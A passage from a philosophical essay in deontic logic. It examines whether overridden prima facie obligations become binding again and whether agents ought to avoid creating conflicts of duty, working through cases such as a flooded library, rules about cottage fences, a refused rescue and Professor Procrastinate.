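- O(not-d|T) holds, at 0 against 1. It would be better if no flood threatened, as FC implies.

The result for RI does not depend on how much a flooded library matters. Once p is false, the library floods whether she goes to lunch or not, so both remaining situations include the same charge for it. They differ only in the charge for the promise. If we raised the charge for the flood from 2 to 2,000, meeting her friend would cost 2,000 and staying at home 2,001, and she ought still to meet him. Reinstatement therefore requires only that a broken promise go on costing something after the promise has lost. (The last three rows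 are in the order that Zimmerman's analysis of the accident needs.)

The formula is the same whether she refuses to open the sluice or finds it rusted shut. RI is easier to accept in the second case, because nobody would think that a flood she can do nothing about excuses her from lunch.

The result for FC has a different source. Even the best response to the flood costs 1, because her friend still waits in vain, while a situation without a flood can cost nothing. The flood therefore makes things worse, however well she deals with it. The conclusion that she *ought* to avoid the flood makes sense only if she has some control over it, as she would if she had blocked the stream herself the night before.

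### Adding a duty not to open the sluice

To test RIO, suppose that people are bathing in the channel below the sluice, and that opening it would drown them. Let e stand for this. It brings a stronger obligation not to prevent the flood, O(not-p|d and e), and we charge 4 for breaking it. Three situations are possible when the flood threatens and the bathers are there:

- she meets her friend and leaves the sluice shut, which costs 2 for the library
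- she stays at home and leaves the sluice shut, which costs 3, for the library and the promise
- she opens the sluice, which costs 5, for the bathers and the promise

She ought to leave the sluice shut (a penalty of 2 against 5), and she ought to meet her friend (2 against 3). The flood had overridden her promise by giving her something more important to do. Now that she ought not to do that, the promise determines what she should do instead, as RIO implies. The duty to the library is now outweighed too, but it still counts, so even her best course has a penalty of 2.

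The conclusion that she ought to meet her friend when both d and e hold is not one of the three obligations we started with, and the duty to the bathers has no bearing on whether she goes to lunch or stays at home. In this respect the case is a better test of RIO than the self-defence case.

### What the numbers mean

The numbers stand only for an order of importance. Van der Torre and Tan also attach numbers to obligations, and compare them to the numbers on a temperature scale because they never calculate with them. The totals above do add the numbers, which would matter with other charges. Suppose we charged 1.5 for the danger to the bathers, making it less important than the library. The total for opening the sluice would then be 2.5, more than the 2 for letting the library flood, so two weaker duties would together defeat a stronger one.

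With charges of 1, 2 and 4, smaller duties cannot combine to defeat a larger one, because each charge is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones. The strongest duty on which two situations differ therefore always decides which is better, as it would if we compared the duties one at a time, starting with the strongest. Charges of 1, 10 and 100 would give the same verdicts. Ross's talk of a "balance" suggests that several small duties can combine to defeat a large one, but the three patterns hold whether or not they can.

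How we compare situations matters more than the size of the charges. In van der Torre and Tan's logic, each ordered pair of situations has a number, which is the strength of the strongest obligation that favours one over the other. RI and RIO are valid in this logic, but FC is not, although the paper mentions an argument that it should be. To derive O(not-d|T), we would need something to favour situations without a flood in every pairing. Compare the situation in which she meets her friend and no flood threatens with the one in which she meets him while the library floods. Her promise does not favour either, since she keeps it in both, and the duty to prevent floods only compares situations in which a flood threatens. The table yields FC because it compares only the situations with the lowest charge on each side.

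The validity of RI in that logic is also less informative than it looks. As van der Torre and Tan acknowledge in a footnote, the basic version needs an additional test before an obligation to do two things, such as breaking the promise and opening the sluice, can override an obligation not to do one of them. Without the test, O(k|d) can be derived as well, so the promise is never overridden and cannot become binding again. The table avoids this problem because O(k|d) is false in it and O(k|d and not-p) is true.

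### The same patterns on the fence rules

The ban on fences is O(not-f|T), and the dog rule is O(w|g), where w means that there is a white fence and g that there is a dog. Since a white fence is a fence, the dog rule requires both that there be a fence and that it be white. It therefore has the same form as the obligation to break the promise and open the sluice.

To see what the ban contributes by itself, it is best for now to leave out the rule that any fence must be white. A black fence breaks that rule and having no fence does not, so the rule would give us a reason to prefer no fence to a black one even if the ban had no force.

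RI would give O(not-f|g and not-w), meaning that an owner with a dog and no white fence ought to have no fence. Such an owner has either a black fence, where black stands for any colour other than white, or no fence, and both break the dog rule. Calling the black fence worse would require appealing to the ban on fences, which does not cover cottages with dogs. In the model with two rankings, all cottages with a dog and no white fence are equally far from ideal. According to van der Torre, the rules do not determine whether no fence is preferable to a fence of the wrong colour.

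RIO needs a third rule. Suppose that white fences are forbidden in the High Street, even to dog owners. Writing h for "the cottage is in the High Street", this rule is O(not-w|g and h), and it overrides the dog rule. RIO would then give O(not-f|g and h), that dog owners in the High Street ought to have no fence. But a black fence complies with the High Street rule as well as no fence does. If having a dog is enough to exempt a cottage from the ban on fences, a High Street cottage with a dog is still exempt, so there is no reason to prefer having no fence.

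FC would imply O(not-g|T), meaning that people ought not to keep dogs. But the council has not forbidden dogs, and in the model with two rankings a cottage with a dog and a white fence is as ideal as a cottage with neither.

FC is the pattern whose failure has attracted the most attention. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, discusses Horty's version of the objection to a single ranking, which is that such a ranking makes it wrong to serve anyone asparagus, just as it makes it wrong to keep a dog. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception and considers the conclusion a category mistake, like saying that the number two is blue. The mistake is to infer that being served asparagus is bad because it is unusual. The same inference about the promiser is at least reasonable, because her friend does lose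 something when the library floods.

### How far an obligation ranks situations

The promise and the ban differ in which situations they let us compare. The promise gives her a reason to prefer any situation in which she meets her friend to one that is otherwise the same but in which she does not. That reason settles what she should do when there is no flood. It still applies when there is one, although it usually does not settle what she should do then. So even when her duty to the library outweighs the promise, the promise still settles the choice between going to lunch and staying at home.

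A defeasible obligation means "normally, a ought to be done", and compares only normal situations. A defeasible ban on fences ranks cottages without dogs by whether they have a fence, and does not compare cottages with dogs at all. When the dog rule no longer guides the owner, because she has broken it or because the High Street rule has overridden it, the fence ban therefore does not take its place. In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, van der Torre and Tan (2013) use the same regulations with a cliff in place of the dog, and describe the ban as "completely cancelled" for a cottage next to a cliff.

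The difference also exists among beliefs. Van der Torre considers the default that penguins do not fly and live in the southern hemisphere, which overrides the default that birds fly. Suppose we learn that a particular penguin lives in a zoo in Edinburgh, so part of the penguin default is false of it. In some logics of default reasoning, the whole penguin default then no longer applies, which restores the presumption that the bird flies. Other logics treat penguins as exceptional birds whatever else is true of them, so the presumption is not restored. The second approach is clearly right here, since nobody will expect the penguin to fly because it lives in Scotland. "Birds fly" was a generalisation about ordinary birds, and living in a zoo does not make a penguin an ordinary bird.

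Reinstatement therefore depends on whether an obligation ranks situations that fall short of the best, and the traditional logic of conditional obligation fails to guarantee this. In the system that the Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969, O(a|b) means that a is the case in all the best situations in which b is. Van der Torre notes that it has FC for unconditional obligations but lacks RI. The library case shows why:

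- FC follows by the argument that would forbid dogs on a single ranking, since none of the best situations can have a flood in it.
- Suppose that we change the ranking so that staying at home during the flood is better than meeting her friend during it. The best situation overall is still the one where she meets him and no flood threatens, and the best situation with a flood is still the one where she opens the sluice. Both of her obligations hold, but O(k|d and not-p) is now false, so RI does not follow.

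Hansson's obligations describe only the top of the ranking under each condition, while Ross's promise matters at every level. According to van der Torre, Horty's own logic differs again, with RI but neither FC nor RIO, although Horty argues for RIO. A theory can thus have some of these patterns without the others, so it is risky to treat them as a single mark of prima facie obligation.

### Exceptions for circumstances and exceptions for compliance

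So far, a rule with an exception has applied either to every situation or only to the normal ones. Another option can be built from Parent's paper, which ranks situations by the obligations they violate. One situation is at least as good as another if it violates only obligations that the other also violates. The important question is when to count an overridden obligation as violated.

According to the formal definition, a general obligation is not violated in any situation that meets the condition of a more specific obligation overriding it. The dog rule therefore exempts every dog owner from the ban. A cottage with a dog and a black fence violates only the dog rule, and so does one with a dog and no fence, so the two tie and RI fails.

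In explaining the definition, however, Parent describes the exemption more strictly, as covering situations that both trigger and comply with the overriding obligation. An owner with a black fence has triggered the dog rule without complying with it, so she is not exempt and violates the ban too. An owner with no fence violates only the dog rule. Having no fence is therefore better than having a black one, and RI holds.

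We can again assign a charge of 1 for breaking the ban and 2 for breaking the dog rule to compare these two readings with the one that suits a promise.

| Cottage | Ban lapses for every dog owner | Ban lapses for those who obey the dog rule | Ban always counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| no dog, no fence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog, white fence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog, no fence | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| dog, black fence | 2 | 3 | 3 |

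If the ban lapses for every dog owner, all three patterns fail. If it always counts, they all hold, including FC, since even the best cottage with a dog has a penalty of 1. If it lapses only for those who obey the dog rule, RI holds because having no fence has a lower penalty than having a black one, and FC fails because having a dog and a white fence has no penalty. RIO also holds, because in the High Street a dog owner with no fence has done nothing wrong, while one with a black fence has not complied with the dog rule, so the ban still counts against her.

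An exception can therefore allow reinstatement without working like an outweighed duty, provided it covers what people do in response to a circumstance and not the circumstance itself. For example, under section 87 of Britain's Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, speed limits do not apply to a vehicle in use for fire and rescue purposes if observing them would be likely to hinder that use. If a crew hears of a fire but speeds to a pub instead, the limit binds them because they are not going to the fire, which is the conclusion of RI. But a crew that speeds to the fire has broken no speed limit and has nothing to make up for.

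Van der Torre and Tan's logic for defeasible obligations seems to allow some reinstatement, although they claim that such obligations lack it. With all three cottage rules in place, the logic ranks cottages next to a cliff in the order white fence, no fence, fence of another colour. The colour rule is not responsible for the last step, because the ranking is the same if we add that rule last, when it affects only cottages that are not next to a cliff.

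When we add the cliff rule to the ban, the logic makes cottages next to a cliff exceptional and restores the comparisons in which the ban had put a white fence below the alternatives. It leaves the ban's comparison between no fence and a black fence unchanged. So the cliff rule overrides the ban where they conflict, but the ban still ranks the remaining cottages, much as the promise does after the flood overrides it. "Completely cancelled" fits the model with two rankings in van der Torre's thesis better than this one.

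### The neighbour's view

This shows how an obligation must rank situations to become binding again, but not which obligations rank them that way. The council that banned fences to protect the neighbours' view might, for example, require dog owners to have a white fence so that visitors can tell from a distance that there is a dog. A black fence gives no such warning and blocks the view as much as a white one, so if an owner will not put up a white fence, it would be better for her to have none.

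This judgement supports RI for a rule that van der Torre gives as a standard example of a rule without RI. It depends on the black fence being useless, because then the only consideration left is the neighbour's interest in the view, which counts against the fence. If the council had wanted to keep dogs away from children, a black fence would have served nearly as well as a white one, and might have been better than none in spite of the view. The formula O(w|g) treats every failure to have a white fence as the same, so it cannot represent this difference.

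Suppose instead that the council banned fences so that the village's sheep could wander through the gardens and crop the grass. Sheep will not go near a garden with a dog in it, so a fence there keeps no sheep out, whatever its colour, and the reason for the ban does not apply. An owner with a dog and a black fence has broken the dog rule, but we have no reason to say that she would do better to take the fence down. RI therefore fails here, as van der Torre and Tan expect.

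The rule and its exception are worded identically in the two villages, but the villages differ in whether the reason for the ban still applies when there is a dog. A fence blocks the view of a dog owner's neighbours as much as anyone else's, but it doesn't obstruct sheep that were never going to come in. The view is therefore still a reason against the fence, though a stronger reason outweighs it, while the sheep give no reason against it. The ranking explanation is correct but incomplete, because we need to know whether the reason for the ban still applies to decide which ranking to use.

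Van der Torre could answer that the ban in the village with a view is a prima facie obligation and should be written with the other symbol. This would preserve the claim that defeasible obligations lack reinstatement, but it would also make the claim true by definition.

The reasons behind an enacted rule do not fully determine when it applies, however. A council that cares about the view may still exempt every dog owner from the ban, perhaps because its inspectors can check for a dog more easily than they can judge a shade of paint. The owner with a black fence is then guilty under the dog rule alone, and the court can't also fine her for breaking the ban. Her neighbour has still lost his view for nothing, and may reasonably complain to her about it. Whether "the obligation" comes back therefore depends on which one is meant, since the legal ban does not return but the moral claim that the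 council meant to protect does.

Promises can also be worded like enacted rules. Suppose the promiser had said, "I'll be there at noon unless the stream floods." The stream floods, and she neither opens the sluice nor goes to lunch. Most people would think her friend has a complaint, even though the exception literally covers her, because they would understand her to mean that she would come unless she was busy dealing with the flood. Specificationists can therefore accept RI if they make the exception depend on her responding to the emergency.

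RI therefore does not decide between them and Ross. Their views differ on the case in which she does everything right. If the exception covers her when she opens the sluice, that situation has a cost of 0, like the white fence at the cottage of a dog owner who obeys the dog rule. FC then fails, and she has no duty to make amends. If Ross is right, the situation has a cost of 1. This cost represents her friend's wasted hour, for which Ross thinks she owes him something, and it also makes it better for the flood never to have threatened.

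## What follows when the failure or the conflict is the agent's own fault?

An agent can be at fault in a conflict of duties by refusing to carry out the stronger duty. Under RI, the weaker duty then binds her again. She can also be at fault for creating the conflict herself, perhaps to escape the weaker duty. Under FC, nobody ought to create such a conflict.

### Refusing to save the child

In van der Torre and Tan's example, someone who has promised to go to a birthday party has to miss it to save a drowning child. Suppose she could easily pull the child out but refuses. RI implies that if she does not save him, she ought to go to the party. Van der Torre defends this on the ground that violating one obligation is better than violating both.

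The friend's position supports him. If she lets the child drown and then stays at home, the friend can fairly ask why she did not come. She cannot answer that a child was drowning, because the emergency would have justified her absence only if she had spent the time helping.

Even so, it sounds wrong to tell someone on a riverbank that she ought to be on her way to a party. Part of the reason is that nobody wants to celebrate after watching a child drown, and a decent friend would not expect it. We can avoid this problem by supposing that she promised to sit with a friend in hospital instead. How odd it still sounds then depends on whether she can still save the child.

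Suppose she cannot swim, the only boat has drifted away, and she has already called for help. The child is still drowning, but she can do nothing more for him, so she ought to go and meet her friend, who is waiting. This seems right even if she pushed the boat out herself from spite. She would be to blame for something terrible, but staying on the bank would not make what she did less wrong.

Now suppose the boat is at her feet and she is simply unwilling to use it. "If you won't save him, at least go to the hospital" is still a sensible reproach, but leaving the river also ends her chance to change her mind. Suppose letting the child drown has a badness of 100 and breaking the promise a badness of 1, and that these amounts can be added and averaged. If she goes to the hospital, the total is 100. If she stays, it is 1 if she relents and 101 if she does not. If the probability that she relents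 is q, the expected total for staying is 101 − 100q, which is below 100 whenever q is greater than one in a hundred. She therefore does better to stay by the boat unless her refusal is almost certainly final.

This does not refute RI, because RI applies only if she does not save the child, and nobody can be sure she won't while she still can. But it means RI rarely settles what a person who is merely refusing should do next.

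### Detachment

Logicians call the step from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one **detachment**. In its simplest form, factual detachment, we infer O(a) from O(a|b) and b. Let c mean that the child is drowning, s that the promiser saves him, and v that she visits her friend. She has the obligations O(s|c) and, by RI, O(v|c and not-s). If the child is drowning and she does not save him, factual detachment yields both O(s) and O(v), although she cannot do both.

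Parent and van der Torre derive the same kind of clash from the gentle murder example. If Smith kills Jones, factual detachment implies that he ought both to refrain from killing and to kill gently, which is impossible because a gentle killing is still a killing. They report a consensus that Smith does not face a dilemma. He has only to act as well as he can in a situation he has made bad. The promiser deserves no sympathy for being in an impossible position either, since she can get out of it by picking up the oars.

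The usual remedy is to detach an obligation only when the agent can no longer change its condition. Bengt Hansson read O(a|b) in this way. When b is settled beyond repair, one should do a "to make the best out of the sad circumstances". Necessity detachment, the rule that Zimmerman had to reconcile with prima facie obligations, has the same restriction. We also have to apply it to everything that is settled at the time:

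- While the boat is within reach, c is settled but not-s is not. The promiser ought to save the child, and her obligation to visit her friend remains conditional.
- Once the boat has gone, c and not-s are both settled, and she ought to visit her friend. If we detached from c alone, we would still get O(s), an obligation to do something she can no longer do.

On this reading, the old promise becomes her actual obligation when the rescue becomes impossible, and her refusal alone does not bring it back.

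### Professor Procrastinate

Some philosophers object that ignoring a refusal is pointless when everyone knows it will last. They think that what an agent ought to do can depend on what she would do, even if she could do otherwise. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman describe the dispute as being over whether facts about what she would do even partly determine her obligations. **Actualists** think they do, and **possibilists** think they do not.

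The standard case comes from Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 as Holly Goldman. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took it up in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will find a mediocre reader and get a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes them, the student will get no job. If she agreed, nothing would prevent her from writing the comments, but she would not write them.

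Possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do. Actualists say she ought to decline, because declining would have a better result than agreeing.

The promiser's case has the same structure if the river is a mile away and the hospital is in the other direction. If she went to the river, she could save the child, but she would lose heart on the bank, do nothing, and miss seeing her friend as well. Possibilists hold that she ought to go to the river, while actualists hold that she ought to go to the hospital.

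The main objection to possibilism is that acting on this obligation would produce the worst result, with the child drowned and the friend abandoned. A possibilist can reply that the agent has an unconditional obligation to go to the river and save the child, and a conditional obligation to visit her friend if she will not save the child. This reply relies on RI, so the possibilist has a reason to accept RI as a principle about conditional obligations.

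Another objection is that anyone who knew her would advise her to go to the hospital. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, answers that giving advice is itself an act, and that the best advice to give may be false. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what we say, and many lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left.

Possibilists object in turn that actualism lets people off too easily. It frees Professor Procrastinate from an obligation to help the student merely because she is unreliable. In a harsher example from the encyclopedia, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could refrain from killing on both days. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today.

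### When she could act at once

Jackson and Pargetter soften their actualism by making obligations relative to a set of options. With the boat at her feet, the promiser can save the child, visit her friend or go home, and out of these three she ought to save the child. But if the only options are visiting her friend and not visiting him, she ought to visit him, because if she didn't, she would go home rather than save the child.

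She cannot fulfil both obligations, but Jackson and Pargetter deny that this puts her in a dilemma. If she saved the child, it would no longer be true that she would go home if she did not visit her friend. The obligation to visit him would then disappear, and she would have left no obligation unfulfilled.

Critics call this the lumping problem, because "not visiting him" lumps the rescue together with going home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a man who can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and who would kill someone if he did not gamble. On Jackson and Pargetter's view, when his options are gambling and not gambling, he ought to gamble. RI gives the same result if we detach its conclusion from a mere refusal. Jackson and Pargetter can point out that he ought to go to work when we consider all three options, but he may still ask which obligation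 should guide him.

Smith's later view and the views known as **securitism** avoid the problem by ignoring failures that the agent can prevent now. Roughly, an act is one of her options if some intention she could form now would lead her to do it. She can save the child by deciding to pick up the oars, so her unwillingness makes no difference to what she ought to do. But if no resolution she could form at home would last until she reached the river, a securitist treats her future failure as a fixed circumstance, like bad weather.

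| | Boat within reach, she refuses | River a mile away, she would lose heart | Boat gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | save the child | go to the river and save the child | visit the friend |
| Jackson and Pargetter | save the child; out of visiting and not visiting, visit | go to the river and save the child; out of river and hospital, hospital | visit the friend |
| Securitism | save the child | visit the friend | visit the friend |

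Every row is also compatible with the claim that if she does not save the child, she ought to visit her friend. The rows differ on when that conditional obligation becomes unconditional. The securitist's verdicts seem the most reasonable about what she should do now, but someone who stays away from the river because she knows she is a coward has surely failed the child too.

Michael McKinsey's theory of levels of obligation (1979) accounts for that failure. Suppose Ben can press no button or one of three, which kill one, two and three people respectively. If he presses the third, he violates a primary obligation to press none, a secondary obligation to press the first and a tertiary obligation to press the second. If he presses the second, he violates only two obligations. Similarly, if the promiser goes home, she violates a primary obligation to save the child and a secondary one to visit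 her friend, while if she visits her friend, she violates only the primary one. On this theory, if she saves the child, she never had a secondary obligation. The theory therefore gives an exact meaning to van der Torre's claim that one violation is better than two, without implying that visiting the friend was ever as good as saving the child.

### All or nothing

The moral philosopher Joe Horton (not the logician John Horty) raised a similar puzzle in 2017. Two children are about to die, and you can save one or both of them by sacrificing your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, but wrong to save only one child, because saving both would require no greater sacrifice. Suppose you dislike one of the children and are not going to save both. If saving only one is wrong and saving neither is permissible, it seems you ought to save neither, which is hard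 to believe.

Theron Pummer replies in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* that a wrong act can still be permissible on the assumption that you will not do something better. Without that assumption, you may only rescue both children or do nothing. On the assumption that you will not rescue both, you may rescue one. The permission is conditional, so it does not justify leaving the other child to die.

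The promiser who visits her friend instead of saving the child is in a similar position, since her act is wrong but is the right choice given that she will not attempt a rescue. Her case differs in two ways. First, if she will not attempt a rescue, she is obliged to visit her friend, not just permitted to, because she promised and the visit is only a small burden. You may refuse to save even one child, because you would lose your arms. Second, Horton's reasoning rules out wrong acts, which would leave her nothing to choose, because visiting her friend and going home are both wrong while she could save the child. To conclude that she should visit her friend, we have to rank wrong acts, and her promise lets us do that.

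### Rules and judgements

The debates about detachment mostly assume that "ought" means the same thing throughout. Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, separates two uses. An "ought" may express a normative rule, which ranks courses of action and stays in force when someone breaks it, or a normative judgement about the best course of action, which changes with the circumstances. In Won's example, Jane is called for jury service but doubts that she could be objective, because she was the victim of a similar crime. She can judge that she ought not to serve while accepting the rule that she ought to.

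Won states the difference in update semantics, a theory of meaning that Frank Veltman developed for reasoning about what is normally the case. On this approach, the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to the information of anyone who accepts it. In Won's version, that information consists of the possibilities still open and a ranking of possibilities:

- Accepting a fact removes the possibilities in which it is false.
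- Accepting a rule changes the ranking.
- Accepting a judgement changes nothing. The judgement is a test, which succeeds if the best of the open possibilities are as it describes.

Won's version leaves out rules with exceptions, so to apply it to the promiser we have to add that saving the child takes priority. The ranking then puts saving the child first, visiting the friend second and going home last. Once we accept that the child is drowning, the judgement that she ought to save him passes the test. If we also accept that she does not save him, visiting her friend is the best remaining option, so the judgement that she ought to visit her friend passes. The ranking has not changed, so she is still breaking the rule that she ought to save the child. We can say both that she is breaking this rule and that she ought to visit her friend, without concluding that she ought to save the child and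 visit her friend at once, because the first "ought" is a rule and the second a judgement.

The theory is less helpful when the promiser could still rescue the child, because accepting that she does not save the child removes that possibility from consideration even if she could change her mind. Yet in Won's discussion of Chisholm's man, who ought to help his neighbours, the right judgement is that he ought to go and say he is coming for as long as he can still catch a train. To match this judgement, we should remove a possibility only when the agent can no longer bring it about. Otherwise the promiser could decide not to save the child, treat that decision as a fact she had discovered, and conclude that she ought to go to the hospital.

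Van der Torre and Tan's logic also uses two sets of situations, a complete one for justifying what someone did and a smaller one for deliberating about what to do next. If someone refuses to make a rescue and sets off for the hospital after the boat has gone, her choice may be the best in the smaller set, but the complete set still contains the rescue she refused.

### The coffee machine

In van der Torre's example of FC, the woman who leaves her coffee machine on so that she can get out of a birthday party has plainly wronged her friend. Rushing home to prevent a fire is not wrong, so her fault must lie in having left the machine on. Parent and van der Torre think nobody would dispute this.

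Few people would, but they might explain it without FC, because leaving a hot appliance unattended is careless whether or not one has promised to go anywhere. Suppose instead that she offers to look after a neighbour's frail mother that evening, knowing that nobody else will be available. Once the neighbour has gone out, she must stay. Offering to help is normally kind and creates no danger. It is wrong here because she had already promised the evening to her friend, which supports FC.

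Her motive for creating the emergency, to get out of the party, certainly makes things worse, but she seems to be at fault even without it. If she had forgotten the party when she made the offer, her friend could still say that she ought to have checked her diary. FC does not mention motives, and this case suggests that it does not need to.

English contract law treats self-made excuses differently. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a company hired a trawler that it could not use without a licence. It obtained three licences for its fleet of five boats and gave them to other boats in the fleet. When it argued that the lack of a licence had frustrated the contract, the Privy Council held that the company had brought this on itself and still had to pay for the hire. Refusing the excuse works when the remedy is money. But if the woman with the coffee machine had no excuse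 for leaving the party, she would have to stay while the building burned. According to FC, her excuse for leaving is good, and her fault lies in having made leaving necessary.

The logic of van der Torre and Tan lacks FC but can still show when the woman is at fault. It separates what an agent controls from what she does not, and compares what she did with everything she could have done. Their example is a driver who speeds to prevent a disaster. If the threat was outside his control, we compare only situations in which it exists, and he has violated only his prima facie duty not to speed. If he caused the threat, we also compare situations in which he drove slowly and there was no threat. These are better than what he did, so he has violated an actual duty. Likewise, the woman is at fault if she left the machine on, but not if a faulty cable caused the danger.

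### Arranging one's life to avoid conflicts

In her 1980 paper on moral dilemmas, Ruth Barcan Marcus defended the broader principle that we ought to act so that, if we ought to do one thing and ought to do another, we can do both. She thought the guilt that dilemmas leave behind gives us a reason to arrange our lives and institutions so that fewer dilemmas arise. If one of two conflicting obligations vanished, we would have much less reason to prevent the conflict.

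Marcus wanted to show that dilemmas do not make a moral code inconsistent. On her definition, a code is consistent if there are possible circumstances in which everyone could obey all of it. She compares such a code to a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, but the players could finish a game without conflict if the pack were arranged in the right order. Her principle requires people to arrange their circumstances, where they can, so that their obligations do not conflict.

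FC differs from Marcus's principle in two respects. FC applies even when one obligation clearly outweighs the other, whereas Marcus was concerned with conflicts that leave the agent unable to do everything she ought. FC also takes the weaker obligation as given and forbids the circumstance that triggers the stronger one, while Marcus's principle is neutral about how to prevent the conflict. The woman with the coffee machine could have prevented the conflict by switching the machine off, declining the invitation, or asking her friend to release her.

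### Two promises and a doctor on call

The main objection to FC is that it condemns too much. Any two promises could conflict if a train is late or someone falls ill. A doctor who promises to watch her daughter's school play and then joins the hospital's on-call rota risks having to miss it. Van der Torre reads FC as forbidding any act that might result in a disaster, which covers almost every act. Marcus's principle has a similar problem, since people would most reliably avoid conflicts of duty by having no friends, children or profession.

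One reply is that FC gives the doctor only a prima facie obligation to stay off the rota. Suppose that missing the play carries a penalty of 1 and leaving the ward without a doctor carries a penalty of 2. If she joins the rota and has to treat a patient during the play, the total is 1. If she stays off it, the total is 2. She ought to join, although FC would have required her to stay off if the ward had not needed her. The remaining penalty of 1 represents her daughter's disappointment, for which she should make amends. The same reply applies to the hermit. Friendships and professions bring conflicts, but they also help people and allow us to repay what others have done for us, which usually matters more.

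This reply is convincing about the rota but less so about the general claim that every commitment is slightly wrong. A doctor usually says, "I'll come unless the hospital calls", and her daughter knows what that means. If the promise allows for a call, the doctor doesn't break it by going to the ward, and she has no duty to avoid being on call. FC then fails for the same reason it fails for the council's rule about dogs and fences. FC applies only when she made the promise without that exception.

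The other reply is that FC covers only what the agent controls. Van der Torre adds to his gloss the assumption that every proposition is under somebody's control. The doctor does not make her patients ill, so she is not at fault when one of them needs her. But she does control whether she is on the rota, and the conflict arises because she is on it and a patient falls ill. She can prevent this only by staying off the rota. Van der Torre and Tan avoid the difficulty by assuming that the agent knows everything outside her control. On that assumption, a doctor creates a conflict by joining on a busy night but not on a quiet one. A real doctor does not know which kind of night it will be, so whether she should join depends on how likely a call is and how much each duty matters.

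Control also raises a problem about helping strangers. Suppose someone is on her way to meet a friend, as she promised, and knows that accidents are common on the main road. If she takes the back streets, she will not come across one. FC seems to recommend the back streets because they protect her promise, but there is something shabby about choosing a route to avoid meeting people who need help.

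The answer depends on how we state the condition of the stronger duty. If the condition is that she comes across someone who is hurt, she can make it false by choosing another route, and FC gives her a reason to do so. If the condition is that someone is hurt whom she could help, taking the back streets does not make it false, because someone is still hurt and she could have helped by taking the main road. In that case FC gives her no reason to avoid the injured, although she may still have good reason to leave early.

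## Does defeating the stronger obligation always restore the weaker one?

According to RIO, an overridden obligation binds again once the obligation that overrode it is itself overridden. The self-defence rules (do not kill; kill in self-defence; do not kill a weak attacker) cannot test this, because the third rule would forbid killing a weak attacker even if the general ban on killing stayed overridden.

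To find out whether the ban returns, we can widen the first rule so that it forbids more than the third. Let i mean that you injure someone and k that you kill him, which is one way of injuring him. Let s mean that he is attacking you, and w that he is weak. The rules become:

- O(not-i|T): you ought not to injure anyone
- O(i and k|s): if he attacks you, you ought to kill him
- O(not-k|s and w): if he attacks you and is weak, you ought not to kill him

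RIO now yields O(not-i|s and w), so you ought not to injure a weak attacker at all. The third rule by itself forbids only killing him and leaves open whether you may break his wrist.

Most people would say you may break his wrist if nothing milder will stop him, so the ban on injury has not fully returned. The third rule excludes one way of defending yourself, but the danger you are in is still a reason to use milder force. If you could end the attack by shutting a door, you ought not to injure him at all. The third rule cannot explain this, because it concerns only killing. The first rule returns because you no longer need to use force. RIO gives the right answer when the new circumstance removes the reason for the stronger obligation, but may give the wrong one when the circumstance only rules out the act that this obligation required.

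### Accepting an argument when its attackers fail

Theorists of argumentation, who study how arguments support and defeat one another, have a general account of such chains, published by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung in 1995. In Dung's theory, an argument is acceptable relative to a set of arguments if every argument that defeats it is itself defeated by some member of the set. The most cautious way to apply this definition is to accept every argument that nothing defeats, then every argument whose defeaters are all defeated by arguments already accepted, and to repeat this second step until it adds nothing new.

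Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, illustrates the idea with a bird called Tweety:

- A: Tweety flies, because Tweety is a bird.
- B: Tweety does not fly, because somebody saw that Tweety is a penguin.
- C: The sighting is unreliable, because it took place in a blizzard.

Nothing defeats C, so we accept it first. C defeats B, the only argument against A, so we accept A as well. Argumentation theorists call this reinstatement too. It is uncontroversial here, because C removes our only reason to doubt that Tweety is an ordinary bird. Similarly, if the promiser learns that the accident on the road is a scene from a film, she ought to meet her friend.

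Prakken calls this indirect reinstatement, because C attacks an intermediate step in B. In direct reinstatement, all three arguments conflict over the final conclusion. Suppose there was no blizzard and Tweety really is a magic penguin, and magic penguins fly. The third argument now defeats B because it rests on more specific information. On Dung's definition we then accept both arguments that Tweety flies, the one from its being a magic penguin and the one from its being a bird. The original chain about killing has this form, with the ban on killing in the place of "birds fly".

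### Horty's counterexamples

In *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001), John Horty objected to direct reinstatement. Tweety flies because it is a magic penguin, and its being a bird has nothing to do with it. One might put up with the extra argument, since its conclusion is true. Horty answers with a case in which the extra argument leads to a false conclusion:

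- Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires.
- New Microsoft employees tend to have less than half a million dollars.
- New Microsoft employees in department X tend to have at least half a million.

Jeff is a new employee in department X. The third generalisation defeats the second, which was the only one that conflicted with the first, so by reinstatement we should conclude that Jeff is a millionaire. But we have learned only that he is richer than most new employees, and he might have 600,000 dollars.

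Another of Horty's examples concerns Larry, a public defender who rents a home in Brentwood, an expensive part of Los Angeles. Lawyers tend to be rich, but public defenders, who are lawyers, tend not to be. People who live in Brentwood tend to be rich, but those who rent there tend not to be. It seems obvious that Larry is not rich, because the more specific information supports that conclusion in both cases. Dung's cautious method, however, reaches no conclusion. The argument from Larry's being a public defender defeats the argument from his being a lawyer, but the lawyer argument and the argument from his renting still defeat each other, because neither is more specific. The argument from his living in Brentwood and the argument from his being a public defender defeat each other for the same reason. Every argument therefore has a defeater, so there is none we can accept first.

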